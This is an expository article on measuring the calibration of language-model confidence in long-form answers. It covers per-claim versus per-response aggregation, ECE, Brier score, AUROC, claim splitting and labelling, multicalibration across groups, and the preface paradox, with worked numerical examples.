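# Claim-level and response-level calibration of long-form model answers

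## Confidence, calibration and the claims in a long response

Large language models often answer a question with several paragraphs, and these long answers usually mix true and false statements. A confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that something is correct. Some researchers assign a confidence to each claim, a statement that can be judged true or false on its own, while others assign one to the response, the whole text that a model gives to one prompt. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the claims or responses given that confidence are correct. A model's confidence can be calibrated for claims but not for responses, or the reverse.

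The difference matters for a model's reply such as this invented biography of a botanist: "Ilse Varnholt was a botanist. She grew up in Odense, took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, directed the botanical garden in Aarhus and died in 1961." The two sentences contain five claims.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Varnholt was a botanist | 0.98 |
| Varnholt grew up in Odense | 0.95 |
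| Varnholt took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen | 0.90 |
| Varnholt directed the botanical garden in Aarhus | 0.90 |
| Varnholt died in 1961 | 0.50 |

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns the confidences of a response's claims into one number. The choice of rule matters even for a two-sentence response. A reader who wants to know how much of the biography to believe could take the average, about 0.85. An editor who plans to print it unchecked needs the chance that all five claims are true, which cannot exceed 0.50, the confidence in the year of death.

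Published error rates raise the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors both per claim and per response, on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were wrong and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures are nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim count includes minor errors but the response count does not, so these figures understate the gap between the two ways of counting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies a stricter response-level measure, whether a response contains any error, to conversations that users had flagged for mistakes.

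### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can tell from Varnholt's year of death alone whether 0.50 was the right confidence. The test is to collect all the claims that received 0.50 and see whether about half of them are true. In symbols, a forecaster is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p the forecaster uses.

Suppose a model has given confidences to 100 claims from many responses, and a checker has since settled which are true.

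| Confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every row. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across varied tasks, also found that current models are overconfident on average.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the claims. Here it is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.11. Real confidences rarely take only three values, so evaluators sort them into ranges, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each range with the share of its claims that are true. The result depends somewhat on where the ranges begin and end, because an overconfident claim and an underconfident one in the same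 range can cancel out.

The Brier score is calculated without groups, as the mean of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. A true claim at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total, while a false claim at 0.95 adds 0.9025. The first row of the table therefore contributes 36 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025 = 3.70. The second contributes 6.60 and the third 8.40. The total is 18.70 over 100 claims, so the Brier score is 0.187.

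### Telling true claims from false ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader tell true claims from false ones. Of the 100 claims above, 69 are true. A second model that gave every claim a confidence of 0.69 would have an ECE of zero, because all the claims would fall in one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, but a reader couldn't use its scores to find the 31 false claims.

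AUROC measures how well confidence ranks true claims above false ones, which that model cannot do. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. (AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", an equivalent definition from signal detection.) A score of 1 means every true claim outranks every false one, and guessing scores 0.5. The table has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of a true and a false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 1,624.5 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.76. The constant forecast scores 0.50.

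| Forecast for the same 100 claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.187 | 0.76 |
| Constant: 0.69 for every claim | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.76 |

The last row replaces each confidence with the share of claims in its group that are true. This removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so the constant forecast has the worst Brier score of the three despite its perfect ECE.

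Calibration and ranking can also differ in real systems. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to probabilities on held-out data, to a small Mistral model's answers to trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.010, but AUROC stayed at 0.621. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring methods and includes one with the opposite problem, fair ranking but very poor calibration. This method builds a network linking claims to the sampled responses that support them and scores each claim by PageRank, a measure of how central it is. On biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 with an ECE of 0.71. PageRank values across a network add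 up to 1, so each is tiny, and a reader who took them for probabilities would conclude that nearly every claim was false.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a cut-off between acceptance and rejection, but anyone who uses the scores has to choose a cut-off. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 methods and found most of them highly sensitive to that choice when the data used to set the cut-off differed from the data in use.

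### Where a claim's confidence comes from

The most direct way to estimate confidence in a claim is to give the model the same prompt several more times and count how many of the new responses support the claim. If nine of ten new biographies support the claim that Varnholt directed the garden in Aarhus, that claim gets 0.90. The model can also rate the claim itself, either by stating a number or through the probability it assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the claim holds. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares both forms with resampling. If a developer exposes token probabilities (the probability the model gave each word or word piece as it wrote), their geometric mean over the claim can also be used as a confidence score, as Abbasli and colleagues did for the open models in their study. Resampling ranks claims better than self-rating in most tests.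 With ten extra responses per prompt, Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim by the average probability that a new response implies it. They measured AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies written by five models, against 0.59 to 0.69 for the models' own ratings. However, resampling takes more computation and still gives a high score to a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### Splitting a response and labelling its claims

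Computing any of these measures requires first splitting a response into claims and marking each one true or false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later work follows. Models wrote biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and human annotators revised the splits. Other annotators then labelled each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. A response's score is the share of its statements that the source supports, and ChatGPT at the time averaged 58%. The annotators labelled statements rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single label would have misdescribed them. How finely a response is split also affects the results.

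Like the 2023 design, almost all later work counts a claim as true only if a named source supports it, so a true statement that the source omits counts as an error. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong year of death counts as much as a wrong profession.

Language models now do most of the splitting and labelling, and they usually check claims against the web. A later pipeline, SAFE, added steps that rewrite vague references and drop claims irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore, which followed SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims and reads the neighbouring sentences to do so. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare five training methods, with ten web search results as the evidence for each claim. For its public benchmark tests of GPT-5, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in a response, check them in batches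 of ten with a browsing tool, and mark each true, false or unsure. The newest systems don't follow a fixed sequence of steps. The agent in *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, uses its own confidence to decide which ones need a search, and keeps the evidence for reuse.

Errors in splitting a response into claims are fairly uncommon. Bouchard and colleagues read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated the response, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, 11 of 120 passages had a faulty split, most often a slight shift in meaning, and repairing the faults moved the average score over all 120 by only 0.006. The standard complaint about very small claims is that they lose context, as *TriQua* (2026) notes; nobody can check "She directed the garden" without knowing who she was. *Towards Effective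 Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents a splitter, Claimify, that flags passages whose meaning is unclear even in context. The source text entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted. A rarer but more damaging fault is changing what a claim says. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that does this, so that the list contains a correct date of birth and the response gets credit for a fact it never stated.

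Labelling is the weaker step, and its reliability depends on the material. On the 2023 biographies, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. When Bouchard and colleagues had a second language model regrade a sample of claims, its labels matched the first model's on 89% to 92%. OpenAI's automatic grader for ChatGPT traffic matched human judgements on only 75% of claims, although a manual review of the disagreements suggested that the grader was catching errors the humans had missed. News is harder still to label. Experts in *NewsBench* (2026) reached an agreement of 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, for example how much evidence a claim about "most states" requires.

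Specialists also miss errors when they check claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in research reports from their own fields. The specialists got 60.8% of them right. Most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the figure mainly reflects errors they missed. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which the specialists judged disputes between the existing label and a checking agent's evidence, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. The choice of evidence and grader also affects the results of whole studies. Amatya and colleagues found that changing either one moved their scores more than any of the training methods they were comparing.

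Labelling errors can distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to a large set of claims, exactly 95% of which are true, and a labeller gets one claim in ten wrong at random. The labeller will mark 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the claims as true, so the perfectly calibrated model will show a gap of 0.09. At a confidence of 0.50, the same labelling errors would cancel out and leave no gap. When Bouchard and colleagues scored biography claims by the average probability that a new response implies them, the ECEs lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so label noise could account for a good part of the measured error. Other ways of scoring the same samples did much worse, with ECEs as high as 0.61 for a score that only measures whether the new responses avoid contradicting the claim.

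## What calibrated claim confidence tells you and what it leaves open

Claim-level calibration is a property of a pool of claims taken from many responses. Write f(c) for the confidence in a claim c, and let y(c) be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The confidences are calibrated at the claim level if

P(y(c) = 1 | f(c) = p) = p for every confidence p in use,

where c is a random draw from the pool. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* and Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, both define it this way.

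If the confidences meet this condition, a publisher who prints every claim rated 0.90 from thousands of responses can expect about one in ten to be false. The rate may be different among the 0.90 claims about botanists, or among those in Varnholt's biography. Half of the 0.90 claims about botanists could be false and the confidences would still meet the condition, as long as the other claims rated 0.90 were true often enough to make up the difference.

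### Long responses carry more weight

When claims are pooled, a response with 50 claims counts as much as ten responses with five claims each. Suppose a model gives every claim in eleven responses a confidence of 0.80.

| Responses | Claims in each | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short | 5 | 48 of 50 | 0.96 |
| 1 long | 50 | 32 of 50 | 0.64 |

Of the 100 claims, 80 are true, so the pool is perfectly calibrated. But the average share of true claims across the eleven responses is (10 × 0.96 + 0.64) / 11 = 0.93, so the same confidences are too low by 0.13 when each response counts equally.

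The difference depends on how length and accuracy are related. If n is the number of claims in a response and a is the share of them that are true, then

claim-weighted accuracy − response-weighted accuracy = Cov(n, a) / mean(n).

The two weightings give the same accuracy when response length is unrelated to accuracy. When longer responses are less accurate, as in the table, weighting by claim gives the lower accuracy. To weight a whole calibration test by response, an evaluator gives each claim a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of claims in its response, before calculating the weighted share of true claims at each confidence level.

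Claim weighting suits someone collecting facts from many responses into a database, while response weighting is closer to the experience of a user who reads one response. ECE and the Brier score, calculated over a pool of claims as usual, weight by claim. A model's score therefore depends on how long its responses tend to be and on how finely the splitter divides them, since splitting a passage into more claims gives it more weight.

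When a benchmark mixes different tasks, one task can supply most of the data. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark whose main tasks contain 54,797 small units of output. A task on DNA sequences supplies 28,972 of these from 300 prompts, while 300 matrix multiplication prompts supply 863. If all the units were pooled, the DNA task would outweigh the other five combined, so Amit and colleagues calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results.

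### Ranking across responses and within one

Pooling claims across responses can also make a model look better at spotting its own errors than it is. Suppose a model writes biographies of five famous people and five obscure ones, with 20 claims in each. It rates every claim about the famous people 0.90, and 90% of them are true. It rates every claim about the obscure people 0.30, and 30% of them are true. Over all 200 claims, the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.81. But all 20 claims in any one biography have the same rating, so the ratings don't help a reader of that biography decide which claims to check first.

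Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives an exact formula for this effect:

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between.

Bulut derived this formula for repeated attempts at mathematics problems, but the algebra is the same for claims in responses. "Within" is the AUROC for pairs of a true and a false claim from the same response, "between" is the AUROC for pairs from different responses, and λ is the share of all pairs that come from the same response. In the example, 600 of the 9,600 pairs come from the same response, so λ is 0.0625. The within AUROC is 0.50, because every such pair is a tie, and the between AUROC is 0.833. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.0625 × 0.50 + 0.9375 × 0.833 = 0.81.

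λ falls as the pool grows, and with 100 biographies in the same proportions it would be about 0.006. On a benchmark with hundreds of responses, the comparison that matters to the reader of a single response has almost no weight in the pooled AUROC.

Real detectors show the effect to different degrees. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts whether an attempt at a problem will succeed from the model's internal state after the first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than guessing. The method was detecting how hard the problem was. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares detectors that score several answers to each question. On the TruthfulQA dataset, one of them, HARP, ranked answers noticeably less well within questions than across them. The gap was much smaller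 on the TyDiQA-GP dataset.

A method with better calibration can be worse at this kind of ranking. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) tested ways to score a model's repeated attempts at the same question, including the reasoning, for a weighted vote on the final answer. The confidence models stated in words had the best ECE and Brier scores after rescaling, but it helped the vote least. The probability a model gave to the word "True" was less well calibrated but helped more. A measure of ranking within each question correctly ordered all the methods by how much they helped the vote, while ECE and the Brier score did not.

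### SALT's test of ranking and calibration

Amit and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking for long outputs. They call the pooled figure macro-AUROC and the within-response figure micro-AUROC, following Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*. (*Atomic Calibration* uses "macro" in another sense, for the calibration of whole responses.)

Each SALT prompt has a single correct answer, which is known in advance. In the six main tasks, models do the following:

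- multiply matrices
- compute Kronecker products, which combine two matrices into a larger one
- predict the output of Python functions
- work out which variables a set of logical formulas settles
- replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement
- list all the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours

The smallest units are single items, such as a matrix entry, a DNA letter or a word. A line is a larger unit and might be a row of a matrix. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit in the same position in the reference answer. Amit and colleagues tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and measured confidence mainly from the probabilities the models assigned to the tokens of their final answers.

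Exact answers matter because random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If true and false units are equally common and one label in ten is wrong, a real AUROC of 1 would be measured as 0.90, and one of 0.80 as 0.74, according to Amit and colleagues' formula. Studies of prose claims have less reliable labels, so they probably understate ranking ability.

Even with perfect labels, ranking within a response was poor. For many models, micro-AUROC on the smallest units was between about 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Macro-AUROC was clearly higher for lines than for the smallest units, consistently across models (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). Because that comparison pools all responses, part of the advantage of lines could come from differences between prompts.

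The strict matching by position may also explain some of the weak ranking. If a model skips one word in a list, the matching marks the later words wrong, even when the model copied them correctly and high confidence in them was justified. The gap between lines and single units was much larger in the word-listing task than in the DNA task, and Amit and colleagues suggest position as one of several possible causes.

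Matrix entries and DNA letters are also very different from facts in prose. Claims in a biography vary more in difficulty, since a profession is usually easier to get right than a year of death, so confidence may separate true claims from false ones better within a biography than within a matrix. Published results for prose don't settle this. In *Atomic Calibration*, resampling reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 on biographies written by three small models. But the 500 subjects ranged from prominent to obscure, and a single AUROC for the whole dataset can't separate how well confidence ranks claims within a biography from how well it ranks claims from different biographies.

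Calibration in SALT varied much less with unit size. On average, ECE was slightly lower for the smallest units than for lines, though the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six tasks. These figures describe confidence after correction. The correction that gave the lowest ECE sorted scores into bins and replaced each score with the share of units in its bin that were correct in separate data. A correction like this should lower ECE for units of any size, so the stable results are weak evidence about the models' raw confidence. The correction also made the ranking worse, because units in the same bin end up with the same score.

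Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, where only one model in each pair was trained to reason step by step. The reasoning models were more accurate and had lower ECE, but their confidence was worse at ranking correct units above incorrect ones. In a further analysis, higher accuracy explained the whole improvement in ECE.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

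A calibrated pool can contain groups of claims whose confidence is far from their accuracy. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) gives the example of two users who ask different questions and receive every answer with a confidence of 0.8. All of the first user's answers are wrong and all of the second user's are right, so their calibration errors are 0.8 and 0.2. With four users of the second kind for every one of the first, the pool would be perfectly calibrated.

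Within a pool, calibration can also vary with position in the response. In SALT, the uncorrected average token probability had an ECE of about 0.2 near the start of a response and more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell as the response went on. An experiment that altered earlier output showed that this was partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely.

Liu and Wu looked for such groups in biographies. They took 8,541 people from questions users had asked Google and had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, write a biography of each. The Llama biographies averaged 24 claims and the Mistral ones 35. They scored the claims by resampling, with four more biographies of each person. They sorted the people by sex or gender, region, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties, such as birthplace or occupation,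 the public database Wikidata recorded for them. Grouping people by single attributes and by pairs gave 77 overlapping groups.

Liu and Wu measure the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The figures below are square roots of that measure, which puts them on the same scale as the confidences. After Platt scaling, the typical gap was 0.015 across all of Llama's claims but 0.241 in the worst group. Liu and Wu report this as a 263-fold difference in squared error, which is a 16-fold difference in the gap itself. Mistral's results were almost the same, at 0.017 and 0.239.

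The worst group for both models was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. The five groups that improved most from group-specific correction also consisted of people with few properties. For Llama after Platt scaling, the calibration gap was 0.194 for those who also had an IMDb entry and 0.156 for women. Liu and Wu attribute this to the models having seen less about these people in training. But the gap was not large for everyone with few properties. It was 0.163 for those who did not play professional sport and 0.053 for those who did.

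### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, as well as overall. In its exact form, the condition is

P(y(c) = 1 | f(c) = p, c in g) = p for every confidence p and every group g on the list.

Real data never satisfy this perfectly, so the working definition sets a tolerance α. The average squared gap in each group must be less than α divided by the group's share of the pool, which allows larger errors in smaller groups. Calibration is harder when groups overlap. A claim about a European woman with few recorded properties belongs to three groups, and correcting the confidences for one group changes those in the others. Without overlap, an analyst could calibrate each group separately.

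One solution is to correct the groups one at a time, a procedure known as patching. Suppose 1,000 claims have a confidence of 0.75 and 750 of them are true. Of these claims, 200 are about people with few recorded properties, and only 90 of the 200 are true, a share of 0.45. The remaining 800 claims include 660 true ones, a share of 0.825. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, it multiplies the squared gap by the combination's share of all claims.
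2. It picks the combination with the largest result. Here that is the 200 claims, whose gap of 0.30 outweighs the smaller gap of 0.075 among the other 800.
3. It shifts the confidence of those claims by the gap, from 0.75 to 0.45.
4. It recalculates everything and repeats, until another patch no longer reduces the error on the data used for fitting.

Liu and Wu applied this to histogram binning, which makes the same kind of correction for each confidence level regardless of group. They also tried a version of Platt scaling that adds an adjustment for each group to the fitted curve. The table gives the typical gaps for Llama.

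| Correction | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.651 |
| Histogram binning | 0.094 | 0.278 |
| Histogram binning with group patches | 0.019 | 0.122 |
| Platt scaling | 0.015 | 0.241 |
| Platt scaling with group adjustments | 0.012 | 0.079 |

Using the groups reduced the error in the worst group by more than half and did not harm calibration overall. It also helped, though less, with guarantees for whole sets of claims. Better calibration did not always make the confidences useful for telling true claims from false ones. When Liu and Wu scored claims by the probability the model gave to "True", group adjustments lowered the worst group's Brier score from 0.305 to 0.250, the same score as giving every claim in that group a confidence of 0.5.

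Some of the gap for people with few Wikidata properties may come from the labels. Llama 2 7B, a weak model by current standards, did most of the checking against Wikipedia. People with so few properties probably also tend to have short Wikipedia articles, and a true claim that the article leaves out is labeled false. If so, a correction for this group would partly adjust the confidences to match what Wikipedia covers.

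Multicalibration also works only for the groups on the list, and it needs many claims from each. Liu and Wu left out groups that made up less than 5% of the test data. When they repeated the study with 683 people instead of 8,541, group adjustments to Platt scaling reduced Llama's worst gap only from 0.224 to 0.188.

A single response has far too few claims to serve as a group. Llama's 24 claims per biography, spread evenly over the five confidence levels that Liu and Wu used, would leave about five at each level. If five claims rated 0.75 each had exactly that chance of being true, independently of one another, all five would be true 24% of the time and two or fewer would be true 10% of the time. With that much variation, one biography can't show whether its confidences need correcting.

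## What a single confidence for a whole response can mean

A single confidence for a whole response depends on how we define a correct response. Correctness can reasonably be defined in several ways for a long text, and the confidence estimates a different quantity under each definition.

Suppose a response makes 20 independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The table gives the right confidence for the whole response under each reading of "correct".

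| Reading of "correct" | Right confidence |
|---|---|
| Expected fraction true (the average share of claims that are true) | 0.95 |
| All-true probability (no false claims) | 0.36 |
| At most one false claim | 0.74 |
| At most two false claims | 0.92 |
| No serious error, if one error in five is serious | 0.82 |
| Correct final answer, if one of the claims states it | 0.95 |
| Graded quality score | Depends on the grading rules |

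If a response makes 20 independent claims, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or 0.358. The probability that exactly one is false is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 0.377, so the probability of at most one error is 0.74. The probability of exactly two errors is 0.189. If one error in five is serious, each claim has a 0.01 chance of being seriously wrong, and the probability that the response contains no serious errors is 0.99^20, or 0.82.

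A system that gave 0.95 to every response of this kind would be perfectly calibrated if the score meant the fraction of claims that are true, but 0.59 too high if it meant the probability that all the claims are true. For that probability to reach 0.95, each of the 20 claims would need about a 0.997 probability of being true.

Most of these readings have a yes-or-no outcome, so calibration works as it does for claims: among responses given a confidence p, a share p should meet the standard. The fraction true and a graded score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If S is the score and F is the confidence in the response, the condition becomes

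mean(S | F = p) = p for every confidence p in use.

Very different sets of responses can satisfy a condition on the mean. Suppose ten responses each have a confidence of 0.50. The condition holds whether every response is half true or five are entirely true and five entirely false. An editor who prints only flawless responses could use none of them in the first case and five in the second.

### Length, severity and abstention

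The fraction of claims that are true doesn't measure how much a response covers. A response with one false claim in five scores 0.80, and adding 15 safe, true claims raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the false one. Adding claims can't raise the probability that all the claims are true, and it lowers that probability unless every added claim is certain.

Allowing up to k errors means a small slip doesn't fail a response, but the same limit is much looser for a short response than for a long one. Two errors are 40% of the claims in a five-claim response and 2% of the claims in a 100-claim response. A standard of no serious errors requires someone to decide which errors are serious. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model to label each error major or minor.

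For a question with one right answer, the natural standard is whether the final answer is correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to such questions into accurate, wrong and abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. It was therefore right on 46% of the questions it attempted. An average confidence of 0.46 would be about right if the evaluator leaves out abstentions, but far too high if the evaluator counts them as failures.

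Abstention also causes problems for long responses, because a response that declines to answer makes no claims. It therefore passes the all-true test, but its fraction of true claims is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A graded score can penalise omissions and irrelevance, which the readings based only on false claims leave out. But it also tends to rise with length, unlike the all-true probability, which tends to fall. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, scores each response against a list of criteria, and a longer response has more chances to meet them. OpenAI now deducts points from responses longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the version for clinicians, this adjustment lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

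### The preface paradox

In the 20-claim response, every claim is very likely to be true, yet the response as a whole probably contains an error. Philosophers have long debated a version of this situation. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, begins with the custom of thanking colleagues in a preface and taking the blame for any remaining errors. Some authors go further and say that there are errors. The argument runs as follows:

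1. The author believes each statement in the book, and each of these beliefs is rational.
2. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, among statements the author had also believed. It is therefore rational to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false.
3. The statements cannot all be true if at least one of them is false. The author therefore holds beliefs that are logically incompatible, and knows it.
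4. It is never rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be incompatible.

Each premise is plausible, but together they imply that the author is both rational and irrational. Makinson tentatively answers that a belief can be rational on its own without belonging to a rational set of beliefs. The example shows only that each belief is rational, including the one in the preface. Makinson accepts that the author's beliefs as a set are not rational and that the author ought to change them, and calls this consequence "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome". Changing them is also hard, because the author has no evidence about which statement to give up.

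The probabilistic reply replaces belief with degrees of confidence. An author who is 0.95 confident in each of 20 independent statements should be 0.64 confident that at least one is false, and these confidences obey the laws of probability. The conflict appears only if the author believes every statement above some confidence threshold and also believes whatever those statements jointly imply. Raising the threshold only postpones the problem to longer books. An error becomes more likely than not at 14 independent statements if the author is 0.95 confident in each, and at 69 if the author is 0.99 confident in each.

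The reply depends on stating the paradox in terms of separate statements. Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, describes an author who thinks it highly probable both that everything in the book is true and that the book contains errors. Those two probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both be high. Makinson's author is confident in each statement but need not be confident that all of them are true.

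Critics of the probabilistic reply object that it doesn't address the original puzzle, which was about what it is rational to believe. The author asserts the statements outright, without attaching a probability to any of them. Critics also object that the reply weakens ordinary deductive reasoning. Someone who believes every premise of a valid argument normally expects to be entitled to believe the conclusion, but 20 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95, guarantee only that the conclusion's probability is at least about 0.36. Defenders accept this result because they think a long argument from uncertain premises should leave its reader in some doubt.

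Confidences are probabilities, and small chances of error add up over a long response. A model can therefore be highly confident in each sentence and still be right to warn that the response probably contains an error, though the warning does not help a reader find it.

### Confidence as a distribution over scores

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single confidence of x% is ambiguous for a long answer. It can mean "I am x% confident that the answer is 100% correct", or it can mean certainty that the answer is x% correct. To avoid choosing between these readings, they propose giving a probability to each possible correctness score.

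For the 20-claim response, scored by its fraction true, the distribution would assign a probability of 0.36 to a score of 1.00, 0.38 to 0.95, 0.19 to 0.90, 0.06 to 0.85 and less than 0.02 to anything lower. This distribution gives the expected fraction true, the probability that all claims are true and the probability of at most k errors, but not the probability of a serious error, because the scores treat all errors alike.

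Huang and colleagues treat correctness as a distribution too, since two graders may score the same answer differently. On three of their four tasks they used GPT-4 as the grader. They obtained the model's confidence distribution in two ways:

- **Self-grading:** the model grades its own answer several times, without seeing the reference answer. The share of attempts that give a score becomes the confidence in that score.
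- **Self-consistency:** the evaluator scores each resampled answer for similarity to the original. The share of answers at each level of similarity becomes the confidence in that score.

They then compare confidence with correctness using three metrics. ECE-M extends ECE to several score levels. For each level s, it measures the gap between the probability given to s and how often answers receive s, then averages the gaps, weighting each level by its frequency:

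ECE-M = Σ P(S = s) × ECE(s).

The second metric is the correlation, across answers, between the average of the confidence distribution and the average correctness score. The third, selective F1, tests whether an evaluator can use confidence to pick out good answers. The evaluator sets a quality bar, such as 0.8, and keeps the answers whose probability of reaching it is high enough. Precision is the share of kept answers that reach the bar, and recall is the share of answers reaching the bar that the evaluator kept. Selective F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

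The tests covered five models, all now old, including GPT-3.5 and several Llama models. The table shows average results for two of the tasks, ASQA (answering ambiguous factual questions) and CNNDM (summarizing news articles). Lower is better for ECE-M, and higher is better for the other two metrics.

| Task and method | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, self-grading | 0.290 | 0.163 | 0.585 |
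| ASQA, self-consistency | 0.183 | 0.468 | 0.616 |
| ASQA, sentence likelihood | 0.282 | 0.007 | 0 |
| CNNDM, self-grading | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.920 |
| CNNDM, self-consistency | 0.645 | 0.155 | 0.900 |
| CNNDM, sentence likelihood | 0.772 | −0.075 | 0 |

Self-consistency worked better on the factual questions, and self-grading worked better on the summaries. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between two answers is easier to measure when the answers consist of facts.

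The sentence likelihood rows show a weakness in ECE-M. Sentence likelihood uses the probability the model gave to its own text, which is so small for a long answer that nearly all the confidence lands on a score of 0. The forecast is useless, yet its ECE-M on ASQA is slightly better than that of self-grading. This can happen because, if six score levels are equally common, a forecast that always puts full confidence on 0 has a gap of 5/6 at that level and 1/6 at each of the other five, for a weighted average of only 0.28. ECE-M also ignores the distance between levels, so when an answer scores 1, full confidence in 0.8 counts as just as wrong as full confidence in 0.

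Selective F1 partly measures how good the answers are. GPT-3.5 had the highest selective F1 on all four tasks, although on ASQA it had the worst ECE-M and the lowest correlation of the five models. It wrote more good answers than the others, which made good answers easier to select.

The clearest evidence for using distributions comes from two baselines that both measured similarity by word overlap. One averaged the similarities into a single number, and the other kept them as a distribution. On ASQA, keeping the distribution lowered ECE-M from 0.359 to 0.288 and raised selective F1 from 0.052 to 0.335. The correlation stayed at 0.271 because that metric uses only the average.

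### From distributions back to averages

An earlier study, *LitCab* (2023), had given one confidence to a phrase or sentence, on the assumption that it expressed one idea, and had split paragraphs into claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* combines claims with score distributions in its formal definitions. It scores a response x by y, the fraction of its claims that are true, and lets f(x) give a probability to each possible score. A model is calibrated at the response level if

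P(y | f(x)_y = β) = β for every β from 0 to 1,

where f(x)_y is the probability that f(x) gives to the score y. If many responses are given a 0.38 probability of scoring exactly 0.95, about 38% of them should get that score.

Researchers usually compute something simpler. They average the claim confidences, or ask the model for one number for the whole response, and measure the gap between that number and the fraction of claims that are true. Several methods tested in *Atomic Calibration* produce a single number like this, for example the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about the whole response. A single number does not give a probability for every possible score, so it cannot be checked against the formal definition.

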